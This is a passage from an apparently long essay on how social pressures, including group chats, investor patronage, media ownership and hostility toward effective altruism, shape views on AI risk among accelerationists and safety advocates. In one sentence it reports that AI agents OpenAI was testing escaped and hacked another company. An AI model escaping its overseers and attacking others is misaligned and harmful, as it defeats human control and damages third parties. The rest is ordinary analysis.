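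In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, the physicist Nielsen (2023) quotes Buterin's explanation that the "d" in "d/acc" can stand for defence, decentralisation, democracy or differential. Buterin wants people to speed up the technologies that protect them, such as vaccines and secure software, ahead of those that make attack easier. He doesn't think the pursuit of profit alone will produce the right order. He used a cartoon to show how his view differs from accelerationism. In the accelerationist version, a bear is chasing a boy along a single road to a bright castle, so he has to hurry. In Buterin's version, the bear is still there, but the road forks, and the other branch leads to a dark castle in a thunderstorm.

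Buterin also wrote that AI might become "the new apex species on the planet", and put the chance of a terrible outcome such as extinction at around 10%. This contradicts Andreessen's claim that AI can't want anything. Yet Andreessen shared the essay approvingly, and so did AI Notkilleveryoneism Memes, an account devoted to the dangers of AI. Rob Wiblin interviewed Buterin in 2024 for 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with roots in EA, and thought the essay might be the only thing Andreessen and the account had ever both endorsed.

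Buterin thought people liked the essay because he took two fears seriously at once. Many people who dislike talk of AI risk are more afraid of a world government that uses AI to control everyone, and they think most safety proposals make that more likely. Wiblin also suggested, cynically, that everyone liked the essay because it didn't choose a side. Buterin replied that there were more choices to make than whether to go faster or slower, and that he could do the most good by telling people who want to build things what to build. The name probably helped as well, because ending it in "acc" still presents builders as the heroes.

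Buterin's d/acc is weak evidence that e/acc tolerated dissent. He was already rich and famous, and he had invented a technology that many e/accs admired, so their disapproval couldn't have hurt him much. An unknown account with "e/acc" in its name might have had a colder reception if its owner had announced a 10% chance of extinction.

His disagreement also produced a second label without changing the first. Entrepreneur First, a start-up incubator, launched a programme called def/acc for founders working on defensive technology. Buterin, Hanson and Dourado spoke at a one-day summit on d/acc in November 2024 (*d/acc closing panel*, 2024). Two months later, *Vitalik's new article* (Buterin, 2025) reviewed d/acc's first year. According to Coinlive, he proposed making the developers, deployers and users of AI legally responsible for it, and equipping industrial hardware with a means of imposing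 a worldwide "soft pause". Jezos and bayeslord had founded e/acc partly to oppose that sort of control.

If the people with doubts moved to d/acc, those still calling themselves e/acc would have agreed with one another more, even if nobody had changed their mind. The camps kept some contact. In April, the a16z Podcast carried *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026), in which Buterin and Verdon debated whether anyone can or should steer AI. Nielsen admired Buterin's essay but had mixed feelings about its label. He noticed that the visions that survive all have good names and tend to acquire tribes, and he thought "tribe is often the enemy of good thought."

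### Why people stopped wearing the badge

By 2026 some observers were writing about e/acc in the past tense. One essayist suggested that it had peaked in the summer of 2024 and called it mostly dead, with hardly a mention on Twitter or the popular technology podcasts. The essayist compared it to the "hacker" identity of the early internet, when knowing your way around a network made you special until everyone went online. Similarly, believing in AI set a person apart while others doubted that it mattered, but no longer did once AI was an ordinary part of office software.

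This explains well why someone might drop the tag and keep the beliefs. But members of the AI safety community had always believed at least as strongly that AI matters. E/accs differed from them in thinking that the danger was small and speed was good, and many people still disagreed with both views in 2026.

The same essayist also blamed worries about jobs, the many mediocre AI products and the arrival of cheap Chinese models. People disappointed for these reasons might give up the beliefs as well as the label.

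E/acc may instead have faded because its supporters got much of what they wanted from government and so had less need to advertise their side. Or it may have gone out of fashion. Santiago Cortés was already comparing the tech world's ideologies to fast fashion in 2023. In *The Corpse of Accelerationism*, Noys (2025) describes a similar end for the older, mostly academic accelerationism. He writes that the passions it aroused have faded and few accelerationists remain, and he suggests that more urgent debates may have eclipsed it.

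The tag's decline may also be smaller than it looks, because the evidence for it, like the evidence for its rise, is based on impressions. A researcher could find a few hundred people who removed the tag and read what they have posted about AI since. Their posts would help show whether they still think AI is safe and want it developed faster.

### Karma and p(doom)

The AI safety community has its own ways of showing approval. On LessWrong, readers vote posts and comments up or down. The votes add up to a score called karma, and people with more karma cast heavier votes. Established members therefore have more say than newcomers over what everyone sees, which could encourage newcomers to write what established members like.

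Readers can also vote separately on whether they agree with a comment. This lets them reward a good argument for a conclusion they reject, which a like on Twitter doesn't. It is a sensible safeguard, but it relies on readers judging arguments fairly. If most of them are already worried about AI, a case for staying calm may seem weaker to them than it is. Brady and colleagues didn't study forums like this one, but their account of learning from feedback isn't specific to optimists. Worried people also post on Twitter. One admirer of Buterin's essay complained that Eliezer Yudkowsky had been looking for chances to put people down there while Buterin was trying to bring people together.

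People worried about AI also like to ask each other for a p(doom), the probability they give to AI causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Someone who answers 50% can signal roughly who their friends are and which policies they favour, just as someone with "e/acc" in their display name can. Unlike a label in a display name, though, a p(doom) can reflect small changes of view. When Wiblin asked for Buterin's latest figure, Buterin said it had slipped from 10% to perhaps 8% or 9%, mainly because AI seemed to have improved less over the past year than over the year before. He was also tentatively encouraged by signs that companies were taking more care.

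Wiblin then gave his own figure, about 10%. He called it an almost maximally inconvenient number, because one chance in 1,000 would justify going fast and one in two would make that crazy, but anything between 1% and 10% leaves a person unsure what to do. He and Buterin may have arrived at similar figures by weighing similar evidence. The figure may also be a comfortable one to give in that company, because it lets a speaker sound serious about the danger without sounding hysterical.

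## Opposition to effective altruism as a source of shared identity

Katja Grace found few beliefs that all e/accs share, but they do have a common opponent in effective altruism. If that opposition holds the movement together, its members can disagree about much else and still feel they are on the same side. They would also have a reason to reject an idea simply because effective altruists like it.

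### From FTX to the Pentagon

E/acc's founders set the movement against EA from the start. They launched it in May 2022 with a name that mocked EA, which was still growing steadily at the time, according to Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). That November, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed. He was one of EA's most prominent donors, and a court later sentenced him to 25 years in prison. The collapse made EA much easier to mock, but it happened too late to explain why e/acc opposed EA in the first place.

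The fraud reflects on EA, but it has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous. According to The New Republic's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, Bankman-Fried admitted to a journalist afterwards that his altruism had been a cover for pursuing wealth and power. If that was true, EA's leaders had trusted a man who only pretended to share their values. If his altruism had been sincere, careful reasoning about how to do good hadn't stopped him from stealing.

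Andreessen's manifesto of October 2023 has a section called "The Enemy", but the full text never mentions effective altruism. The section lists twelve names for what Andreessen considers a six-decade campaign against technology, including "existential risk", "sustainability", "social responsibility" and "risk management". 404 Media described the list as enemies of technological progress and of AI specifically, yet most of the names have no particular connection with AI. Andreessen's longest complaint is about the Precautionary Principle, the idea that nobody should do something that might cause serious harm until they have shown it to be safe. He blames it for holding back nuclear power.

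Andreessen writes that his enemies are bad ideas rather than bad people, but a few lines later he also lists failing institutions and an "ivory tower" of experts who, he says, play God with other people's lives. He says that people who believe the bad ideas suffer from ressentiment, a mixture of bitterness and rage, and then invites them to join him because "the water is warm". Readers who accept this description of his opponents have little reason to listen to their arguments.

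Fortune (2023) described both of Andreessen's essays that year as largely about bashing ideological opponents. That is a little unfair to the manifesto, which spends far more words on his own views about markets, energy and growth. He also opposes much more than EA.

The optimists gained a more specific grievance a month later, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Two of the four directors who removed him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to effective altruism. Nearly all of the company's staff threatened to leave, and Altman had his job back within five days. Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, blamed the directors' belief in effective altruism.

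OpenAI later said that an outside law firm had reviewed the dismissal and attributed it to a breakdown of trust, not to worries about safety or the pace of development. But the story of an EA coup was appealing. After FTX had made EA look foolish or crooked, the board crisis made it look powerful enough to wreck the best-known company in AI over a weekend. The crisis also showed the limits of that power, since the directors lost to the staff and investors in less than a week.

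By 2025 the main target was Anthropic. On 14 October David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI "czar", accused the company of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, 2025). Regulatory capture is when companies bend their industry's rules in their own favour. Sacks also said Anthropic was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups. Lee notes in *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (2025) that Sacks was responding to Jack Clark's essay on optimism and fear.

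According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, Clark found the attack "perplexing" because his company agreed with the administration on many things. But the accusation fits a doctrine optimists already held. Andreessen's argument about Baptists and bootleggers leads people to expect established companies to ask for rules, and his manifesto lists regulatory capture as an enemy. One way to check the charge is to ask whether the rules Anthropic supported would cost small companies more than large ones. The answer wouldn't show whether Clark was really frightened, because a company can profit from a rule its founders sincerely believe in.

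Not every investor joined in. Within a week, Reid Hoffman, a LinkedIn co-founder and backer of several AI companies, had defended Anthropic (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

The quarrel reached a much larger audience in September 2026. In July, OpenAI had disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped and hacked another company. On 8 September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning in a post that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. A few days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower development. According to *P(doom)* (Mathur, 2026), an account linked to the US Department of War posted on 16 September that the country would "NEVER be an effective altruist country". Another official slogan was "Americanism, not Effective Altruism".

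Yáñez-Richards (2026) reports in *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* that a White House memo called EA catastrophist, globalist and sectarian. Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, compared the fixation on AI safety to Marxism-Leninism. Sacks wrote of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of EA-linked organisations pushing for tougher rules.

Three years earlier, Andreessen had also traced his enemies' ideas to communism, without mentioning EA. The accusation stayed much the same while its target changed, which suggests that many people in the network object to restraint in general and attack whichever group is calling for it at the time.

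### How a common enemy can bind a group

According to social identity theory, people get part of their self-esteem from the groups they belong to, so they like to see their own group as distinct from and better than others. They can do this by praising it or by criticizing a rival. People also tend to grow closer to fellow members when reminded of the group, and an insult from a rival is an effective reminder.

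An engineer who wants to fill the galaxy with machine intelligence and an investor who wants less paperwork may have little to discuss, but they can both enjoy a joke about effective altruists without first agreeing on anything else.

In *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, Steve Rathje and colleagues tested whether posts about political opponents are shared more, using 2,730,215 Facebook and Twitter posts by American news outlets and members of Congress. They counted the words in each post that referred to liberals or conservatives, including politicians' names, and compared those counts with how often the post was shared, controlling for factors such as the account's number of followers. Each additional word about the other side was associated with 67% higher odds of sharing. Words about the poster's own side made no statistically significant difference. The pattern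 was similar on the left and the right, and stronger for politicians than for news outlets.

On Facebook, each word about liberals in a conservative outlet's post multiplied "angry" reactions by about 1.8 and "haha" reactions by about 2.5. A movement that began as a joke is well placed to benefit when people find posts about their opponents funny.

Rathje and colleagues acknowledge that their results are correlational. Posts about opponents may spread because they tend to report scandals, which people would share anyway. Rasmussen, Rathje and colleagues (2025) tried to address this problem in *Negativity and Identity Language Have Additive Effects on Online News Consumption*, using 43,932 headlines. They reported that negative language and references to groups each add to how much online news people consume. E/acc didn't exist when Rathje and colleagues collected their posts, which were mostly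 from 2016 to 2020.

Disliking a rival group might also change what people believe. Earlier research that Rathje and colleagues mention suggests that people who strongly dislike a rival party try to hold different opinions from it. That could explain why some beliefs go together without a logical connection. For example, if effective altruists worry about the release of powerful models, an e/acc gains a reason to support release that is unrelated to the models themselves.

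But accelerationists don't reject a view just because effective altruists hold it. Effective altruists consider preventing pandemics one of the world's most important problems, and Andreessen counts vaccines among technology's great successes. At least on this subject, his belief in technology seems to influence him more than his opposition to effective altruism.

Disliking EA isn't enough to make someone an accelerationist. The New Republic criticizes EA from the left, as a philosophy that gives the very rich a moral excuse to get richer, but it also criticizes EA's opponents in the tech industry. The philosopher Émile Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru group EA with transhumanism and several other hopes for a technological future under the acronym TESCREAL, as Mathur explains. In their view, EA and e/acc seem more related than opposed. All these critics oppose EA without sharing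 e/acc's enthusiasm for speed, so accelerationists must have something else in common, and the obvious candidate is a belief that fast development is good.

### The case against effective altruists' influence

Many objections to EA would stand even if e/acc had never existed.

A few donors fund a lot of AI safety work. They include Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder who gives through Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), and Jaan Tallinn, who helped develop Skype. After Coxon resigned, right-wing users of X started tracing the money behind calls for a slowdown. According to DataRepublican's *I mapped 25+ GB of Effective Altruism material. Here's what I learned*, their searches repeatedly led to effective altruism. These users have a point, because warnings from organisations that share donors are less independent than they look.

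However, donors usually pay people who already agree with them, so the money may explain why a researcher has a job but not what she believes. Outsiders can also check some of the work, whoever paid for it. One of the X users singled out METR, a non-profit organisation that measures what AI systems can do, and other researchers can try to repeat such measurements.

Surveys raise a similar problem when their funder has a stake in the results. The funder can choose the questions and publicise only the answers it likes. For example, more people will agree that companies should "slow down to prevent a disaster" than will agree after reading about the medicines a slowdown might delay. Readers can judge whether this has happened if the pollster publishes the full wording and every result. Surveys that AI companies fund should come with the same disclosure.

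Critics also complain that effective altruists have more say over policy than anyone gave them. The Dossier's *The Pentagon, Anthropic, and The Battle For AI Control* argues that people who think they have calculated the right answer feel entitled to impose it on everyone else. It cites Anthropic's refusal in February 2026 to let the military use its AI for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, threatened to cancel a $200 million contract. Anthropic had just loosened its own safety policy, citing commercial competition, so it seemed to The Dossier that the company would compromise its principles for business but not for the military.

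That is a fair complaint about consistency. But Anthropic already had the contract, so The Dossier goes too far when it concludes that the company opposes American military uses of AI in general. A supplier that turns down a particular job isn't governing anyone, as long as the buyer can go elsewhere. The complaint becomes more serious if only two or three companies can build the best AI.

Others fear central control, as Buterin had noticed. They could cite Amodei and Altman, who told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that no country or company could manage the risks alone and backed international safeguards. Whoever enforced a worldwide limit would need to know who was training large models and be able to stop them, and could abuse that power. Supporters of limits can reply that an unrestrained race may also leave one company or government in control of everyone else. The two sides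 disagree about which outcome is more likely and which would be harder to undo, and neither question depends on who belongs to EA.

*Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, an Economist editorial carried by Hindustan Times, says effective altruists helped to start OpenAI and Anthropic because they wanted people who understood the dangers to control AI's development, but probably sped it up by creating more laboratories. The editorial also credits them with foreseeing how fast AI would progress, and notes that many recent accidents resemble scenarios on EA blogs from years ago, so a person could reasonably trust their forecasts while doubting their plans.

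The editorial also expresses reservations about the philosophy, because effective altruists' aim of the best total outcome for everyone leaves less room for keeping promises or looking after one's own family. DataRepublican cites EA-aligned research that gives 32 shrimp the same "moral weight" as one human, but concedes that the researchers didn't claim to be measuring absolute worth. The White House memo accused EA of preferring to save "shrimp over families". But wanting to avoid being killed by an AI doesn't require caring about shrimp or about people who might live a million years from now.

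The philosopher Peter Singer, whose 1972 essay on famine influenced EA's founders, at first thought the Pentagon's slogan was satire. In *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, he replies that donors have given over $2.6 billion to charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell, which expects the money to save more than 340,000 lives. This is a good answer to anyone who calls EA useless, but it doesn't help settle whether governments should slow down AI.

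Zachary Robinson, who runs the Centre for Effective Altruism, thinks EA's ideas are just strange enough that people can sincerely misunderstand them. EA has no leader, and Khaleej Times quotes a participant at EA's New York conference who denied that its members all think alike. Amodei was a key figure in EA's early days but now distances himself from it. An attack on "the effective altruists" can therefore easily include people who disagree with one another or who no longer use the name.

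### Would the same proposal do better under another name?

The editorial in the Hindustan Times complains that critics of AI doomerism find it easier to "play the nerd than the ball". A researcher could test whether accelerationists judge a proposal by who wrote it. She could show them a rule requiring AI companies to report serious accidents, telling some at random that effective altruists drafted it, others that start-up founders did, and the rest nothing about its origin. If support were lower only among those told that effective altruists wrote it, the attribution would be the cause. She should also run the test on AI safety supporters, with Andreessen named as the author.

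In 2003 the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen published experiments of this kind on American students and welfare policy. Students backed whichever scheme they were told their party favoured, whether generous or harsh, and believed they had judged it on its content. Cohen's results make it plausible that a label could affect how e/accs judge a policy, but loyalty to a political party may be much stronger than dislike of EA.

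Even a clear drop in support might be partly reasonable. If I think an organisation hides its aims, its name on a proposal is some evidence that I have missed something in it. The researcher could allow for this by keeping the proposal very short, or by asking people which part they objected to.

Two real episodes come close to such a test. In one, Andreessen approved of Buterin's essay despite its warnings, perhaps because they came from a friendly author. But Buterin also recommended different policies than other people worried about AI did, and Andreessen may have preferred his.

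The second episode is the reaction to Coxon's post, which DataRepublican says got 170 million views. By DataRepublican's account, right-wing users of X quickly asked whether the calls for a slowdown were part of a campaign, and found the connection with EA only after tracing the funding. They were apparently suspicious already, and the EA label gave them a name for an opponent they already had.

Opposition to effective altruism is easier to recognise as reasoned when it is specific. Belrose, for example, argues that an AI pause would stall alignment research, and the merit of that argument does not depend on whether an effective altruist makes it.

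### Hostility toward e/acc

People in the AI safety community have also found e/acc useful as an opponent. Grace suspected that e/acc looked so large partly because of annoyed critics. Suppose a worried researcher finds an e/acc's silliest post and shares it with a sarcastic comment. If AI arguments work like American politics, her comment will spread further than a careful one about her own side, and it will spread the e/acc's name too. A journalist looking for someone to speak for the optimists will then know whom to call. The researcher's followers may think the silliest e/accs are typical optimists and never read Belrose or Narayanan.

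There is little direct evidence that this happens. Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast *Doom Debates*, puts his p(doom) at 50%. The chapter list for his episode *14-Year-Old Forecaster Challenges My P(Doom)* includes "Are E/ACCs Incredibly Dumb?", a title likely to please listeners who already think so. But the same episode ends with an ideological Turing test, in which a person tries to state an opponent's view well enough to pass for someone who holds it. One podcast isn't enough to tell whether disparaging opponents or trying to state their views accurately is more common.

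Attacks can also help their targets. After weeks of insults from officials and newspapers, Robinson told the news agency AFP that EA was "on an up" and that people were curious to learn about it, citing attendance at the New York conference. He has an obvious reason to sound optimistic, and EA may have been recovering from FTX anyway. But if the Pentagon's posts drew curious people to EA, mockery from the safety community may also have drawn people to e/acc.

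## Private chats, podcasts and investors' patronage

Investors and founders mock effective altruists in public, but they often learn their peers' views privately, in group chats and over dinner. There they frequently talk with people who could give them money, an introduction or a job. A founder who finds that everyone she admires is relaxed about AI may relax too, or may just learn to keep her worries to herself.

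### The group chats around Marc Andreessen

Semafor's *The group chats that changed America* (2025), for which the journalist Ben Smith spoke to about 20 participants, is the fullest account of these circles. In spring 2020 Sriram Krishnan, later the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, started a WhatsApp group called "Build" for a dozen prominent people in Silicon Valley. Andreessen loved it, and within a year Krishnan had started dozens more, on subjects from design to AI. The entrepreneur Erik Torenberg separately set up groups for founders and more political ones on Signal, where messages can vanish after 30 seconds. He told Smith that people had felt social media was a "monoculture" and wanted somewhere to debate, build consensus and feel less alone. E/acc's founders also complained of a monoculture in the tech world.

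Organisers decided who got into these chats. Krishnan's *Group chats rule the world* compares a good organiser to a gardener, who brings in a mix of personalities, removes rule-breakers and prunes members who haven't contributed for a while. Pruning could make a group look more united than it is, since people who disagree may go quiet before they leave. Krishnan also says every chat has an "n-1 group", a second chat with everyone except the annoying member, and he takes this as a sign of health. But if the others find that member annoying because of his opinions, the second chat lets them agree with one another without having to answer him. Krishnan thanks Vitalik Buterin for reading a draft, so at least one person with serious worries about AI was on friendly terms with this circle.

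Some groups were politically mixed at first. Andreessen and the conservative activist Christopher Rufo talked with liberal writers who shared their dislike of censorship in "Everything Is Fine", a Signal group from 2020. The group broke up in July 2021, after two of the writers publicly criticised laws against teaching critical race theory. According to another participant, Andreessen had turned on one of them. Rufo told Semafor that he had considered the chats a good way to radicalise tech elites.

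In May 2022, the month e/acc began, Andreessen asked the conservative academic Richard Hanania for a chat of "smart right-wing people", and Hanania found him eight or ten. The members therefore agreed about a lot from the start. Hanania says that he later objected to Donald Trump's false claims about the 2020 election and felt that the others didn't want to hear it, because defeating the left mattered more to them. He came to see the chat as a "vehicle for groupthink" and left in June 2023. He thought Andreessen had grown more radical, while a friend of Andreessen's told Smith that Hanania was the one who had changed. The messages have disappeared, so neither account can be checked against them, and both men may have changed.

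Torenberg started the best-known group, Chatham House, in summer 2024. It had about 300 members, including the economist Larry Summers and the Democratic analyst David Shor. Torenberg wanted left and right to talk to each other, though two conservative members saw it as a way to bring wavering centrists over to the Republicans. The billionaire Mark Cuban, a Democrat, argued with conservatives there so often that several members compared it to a gladiatorial arena. In April 2025 Joe Lonsdale accused Balaji Srinivasan, whose idea of network states the founders of e/acc admire, of "insane CCP thinking" about China. That month David Sacks complained that the loudest members had "Trump Derangement Syndrome" and asked Torenberg for a new group "with just smart people". The investors Shaun Maguire and Tyler Winklevoss and the broadcaster Tucker Carlson then left.

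These quarrels suggest that members don't simply adopt the group's opinions. Lonsdale and Srinivasan disagreed about China, which many optimists cite as a reason to develop AI quickly. But the departures may have left the group more like-minded, and outsiders may see less disagreement than there is. Lonsdale wrote on X that he and Srinivasan would always be on the same side against "communists and lefty journalists". Smith, who once belonged to JournoList, a private email group of mostly liberal journalists, thought that groups like these encourage conformity and can turn public debate into a contest between teams that have rehearsed their arguments.

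The journalist Max Read thinks the chats led people with similar interests to agree on a strategy, which he compares to what Marxists call class formation. People could do that without changing their beliefs about the world, since they would only have to agree on what to ask for. Lehmann (2025), in *The Group Chat From Hell Has Been Exposed*, goes further and says group chats mainly stop their members from having original thoughts, but this is hard to reconcile with how heatedly the members argue.

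Smith's article is mostly about how many of these people came to support Trump, and it hardly covers AI risk. Someone who stays silent about an election to keep his friends might still argue with them about whether a neural network could deceive its makers. The article therefore shows that these circles could pressure members over their opinions about AI, but not that they did.

### How copying can mislead a large group

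People can mislead one another even when they feel no pressure to agree. Suppose the founders in a chat take turns saying whether a new AI model is safe to release. They initially considered "safe" and "dangerous" equally likely. Each then looked into it privately and reached a conclusion that has a 70% chance of being right.

The first founder reports what she found. So does the second, because if their findings differ, it is only one opinion against another. If both say "safe", the third founder says "safe" too, even if her own research suggests that the model is dangerous. Her finding cancels one of theirs, and the other still makes it 70% likely that the model is safe. The fourth founder realises that the third would have said "safe" whatever she had found, so he learns nothing from her answer and faces the same choice she did. He also says "safe", and so does everyone after him, in what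 is called an information cascade.

The first two founders are both right 49% of the time and both wrong 9% of the time. Otherwise they disagree, their answers cancel out and the next two start afresh. In a large group, the chance of everyone settling on the wrong answer is therefore

$$\frac{0.3^2}{0.3^2+0.7^2}=\frac{0.09}{0.58}\approx 15.5\%$$

A founder who relied only on her own research would be wrong 30% of the time, so copying does help her. But it wastes what the later founders know. If eleven of them wrote down their answers before talking and took a majority vote, the vote would be wrong only when five or fewer were right:

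$$\sum_{k=0}^{5}\binom{11}{k}(0.7)^k(0.3)^{11-k}\approx 7.8\%$$

Five independent voters would be wrong about 16.3% of the time. A chat of 300 people who copy in this way is therefore only slightly more reliable than five people who decide independently.

The example assumes that the founders share only their conclusions. If the third founder also describes the flaw she found, the others can check it and the cascade may never start. Chats are therefore better when members share their arguments, and in this respect Chatham House looks healthier than a Twitter feed full of e/acc tags. The majority vote is also less reliable if all eleven founders have listened to the same podcast. They aren't really independent then, and their majority would be wrong more than 7.8% of the time.

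Founders have followed one another's lead in a group chat at least once. Read notes that a WhatsApp group of more than 200 tech founders seems to have helped cause the run on Silicon Valley Bank in 2023. But believing that an AI model is safe can't make it safe, whereas fear that a bank will fail can help make it fail, because each withdrawal weakens the bank and gives the next customer a better reason to panic.

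### Saying one thing and thinking another

The third founder in the cascade means what she says, since she thinks the others are probably right. A different founder might still be worried but say "safe" anyway. The social scientist Timur Kuran calls this preference falsification, which means publicly expressing a view that differs from your private one because you fear how others will react.

Andreessen admires Kuran's book *Private Truths, Public Lies*. On the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Marc Andreessen*), he explains it with Václav Havel's story of a greengrocer in communist Prague who puts a sign reading "Workers of the World Unite" in his window every morning. Neither the greengrocer nor his customers believe the sign, but each of them is afraid to be the first to say so. Since nobody can tell how many others have doubts, a belief that most people privately reject can last for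 years. It can collapse within weeks once a few people speak up and come to no harm.

Andreessen thinks this happened in Silicon Valley. In his view, people had to recite progressive slogans in public, and the group chats were their samizdat, the Soviet Union's underground literature. He also says that most of the 10,000 or so leading people in the Valley have no firm beliefs and conform without noticing. These claims are about different people, because someone who has sincerely adopted the approved opinion has no secret one to share in a chat.

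Andreessen says people found out whom they could trust by making a slightly risky joke. If nobody laughed, they could disown it as easily as an ironic e/acc tag. He believes that people laugh because a joke reveals something true. I doubt many comedians would agree, and people also laugh at unfair jokes about groups they dislike.

Kuran's theory also applies to Andreessen's friends. By April 2025 one member of the chats told Semafor that people were now afraid to criticize Trump on X. Another had watched writers who prided themselves on their independence "bending toward the billionaires". A worried founder with "e/acc" in his display name might be in much the same position as the greengrocer. An anonymous survey could help show how many such founders there are, because they would have less reason to pretend.

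Newcomer's *Silicon Valley Learns to Love the Government* describes the Hill & Valley Forum of March 2026, where investors and politicians met in Washington and hardly anyone mentioned corruption in the Trump administration. That silence alone is weak evidence of fear, since they may simply not have cared. Speakers were, however, willing to be gloomy about AI. Senator Mark Warner warned that youth unemployment could reach 30% to 35% within four years, whereas techno-optimists usually expect jobs to recover.

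The most powerful people in the industry also disagree about AI in public. *אחרי סוף השבוע המטורף*, an article on the Israeli news site ynet, reports that after Dario Amodei called for slower development in September 2026, Elon Musk said he was right. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, supported placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, as long as no small group controlled the oversight. Sacks replied that companies wanting to slow down should do so without asking permission. A founder who will run out of money in four months has to be more careful about annoying powerful people than these men do.

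### What founders might lose by speaking

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) is unusually open about what it can do for a founder. In *What is New Media?*, Torenberg, Danco and colleagues (2025) write that a venture capitalist's purpose is "to give you power and legitimacy". Their team at the firm runs group chats, dinners and events where talented people can meet and vouch for one another, and helps these people find jobs at companies the firm has backed. According to *What is New Media in 2026*, also from the firm, a16z can promote a founder to a million followers on X and 250,000 newsletter subscribers.

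Investors' patronage can influence what founders say even if no investor asks them to agree with anything. A founder might think that companies should stop releasing their most capable open-weight models and draft a post about it, then remember that her main investor has argued the opposite and write about hiring instead. The investor would never find out that she disagrees. Her employees would see only her cheerful posts and might conclude that nobody serious is worried.

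Patronage can also sort people by belief. People who expect AI to kill everyone probably don't often ask Andreessen to fund an AI company, and he might turn them down if they did. a16z's *The Evolution of the Firm with Ben and Marc* mentions that he personally checks the social media profiles of people who want to work at his firm. He could be looking for bigotry or bad judgement, but applicants who don't know what he's looking for may delete anything he might dislike, including old posts about AI risk.

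Dash (2023), in *tycoon martyrdom charade*, argues that thoughtful people in tech feel unable to criticise extreme views among leading investors, because even well-established companies depend on those investors for funding or deals. This is his impression, not a measured finding. In 2017 the public radio station WFSU reported that women in Silicon Valley found it hard to speak out about sexual harassment if they wanted to succeed there, and that some thought it wiser to be cautious until they reached the top. If dependence on investors can silence people about harassment, it could also silence them about AI, though accusing an investor of misconduct is much riskier than disagreeing with him about technology.

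Founders have some power of their own. a16z describes a "reverse pitch", in which the firm tries to persuade a founder to take its money, sometimes after a dinner with Andreessen that lasts until two in the morning. Founders with only one offer risk more by speaking frankly than those courted by several firms, who can say more or less what they like. If fear of investors keeps founders quiet, they should become noticeably franker after selling their companies.

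### Podcasts and the people who own them

In April 2025 Andreessen, who was at the centre of the chats, hired Chatham House's founder, Torenberg, as a partner and bought his podcast network, Turpentine. In *Introducing Erik Torenberg* (Andreessen and Torenberg, 2025), Andreessen says the two had spoken nearly every day since 2019 and that the firm sometimes called itself "a media company that monetizes via investing". The firm also has a financial interest in AI policy, so its programmes may please its investors as well as its listeners.

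A year later, the firm launched Monitoring the Situation, a network that broadcasts on X around the clock. a16z's *Marc Andreessen* (2026) lists recent episodes with titles such as "The Case Against an AI Pause" and "AI Safety Language Is Destroying the Debate". But it also lists an interview with Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* persuaded many people to worry about AI. The firm's listeners do hear from the other side, though perhaps less often.

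a16z has an answer to people who call this kind of media an echo chamber. It quotes a writer who says that outsiders will always make this complaint about programmes by insiders for insiders, and that closeness to the insiders is what the audience wants. The firm adds that the in-group can keep growing, so there is room for everyone. That answers the charge of snobbery, but a larger group can still hear mostly one side.

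Other investors invite guests to their own shows. The notes to Lonsdale's episode with Guillaume Verdon say it will present the strongest arguments against e/acc, but also describe e/acc as an important movement that "resonates with us". Presenting an opponent's best arguments is a good habit, but those arguments are easier to rebut when no opponent is there to defend them.

AI companies have begun buying media too. TBPN is a daily talk show that many founders watch, and its hosts have ties to the venture firm Founders Fund, according to Newcomer's *The TRUTH about VC Media* (2025). In April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it had bought the show. It promised that the hosts would still choose their guests and make their own editorial decisions. But they report to OpenAI's strategy department, and the company also wants to use their marketing talents outside the show. In Axios' *OpenAI acquires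 tech talk show TBPN* (2026), Sam Altman says he doesn't expect them to go any easier on OpenAI. He may be sincere, but most people would hesitate to criticize their employer in public.

Altman's change of tone makes it possible to test how much an owner matters. In September 2026 he called for slower development of the most advanced models, though he said he didn't want to stop it. If owners shape what their hosts say, TBPN should have grown more sympathetic to caution since then than a16z's programmes have.

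### Patronage in the AI safety community

The AI safety community probably depends on fewer patrons than founders do, so a researcher who loses the confidence of big donors like Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn may have few other places to apply. Some members, especially around Berkeley, also live and socialize with their colleagues. A member who decides that the danger is exaggerated could lose a grant, friends and perhaps a place to live. These are good reasons to suspect pressure, but they are no better as evidence than a list of a16z's services, because neither shows how many people have changed or hidden their opinions.

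AI companies can attract people from either camp. Hashim's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* lists economists and philosophers who have left universities for Anthropic's research institute and Google DeepMind, as well as the former White House adviser Dean Ball, who has joined OpenAI. American professors in these fields typically earn between $80,000 and $124,000, while an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times as much. Hashim worries that such jobs will gradually weaken the judgement of the people best placed to criticise the companies. Ball's defence is that outsiders can't see the decisions that matter most. Both could be right. An economist who feels calmer about AI after a year at one of these companies may have seen reassuring evidence or grown fond of her colleagues, and she may not be able to tell which changed her view.

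## Financial stakes and lobbying

Marc Andreessen believes that AI is safe and that governments should leave it alone, and he will probably be richer if lawmakers agree. Economists who join AI companies also have a stake in their employers' success, usually through a good salary and some shares, but his is much larger. His critics often treat his financial interest as a full explanation of his opinions.

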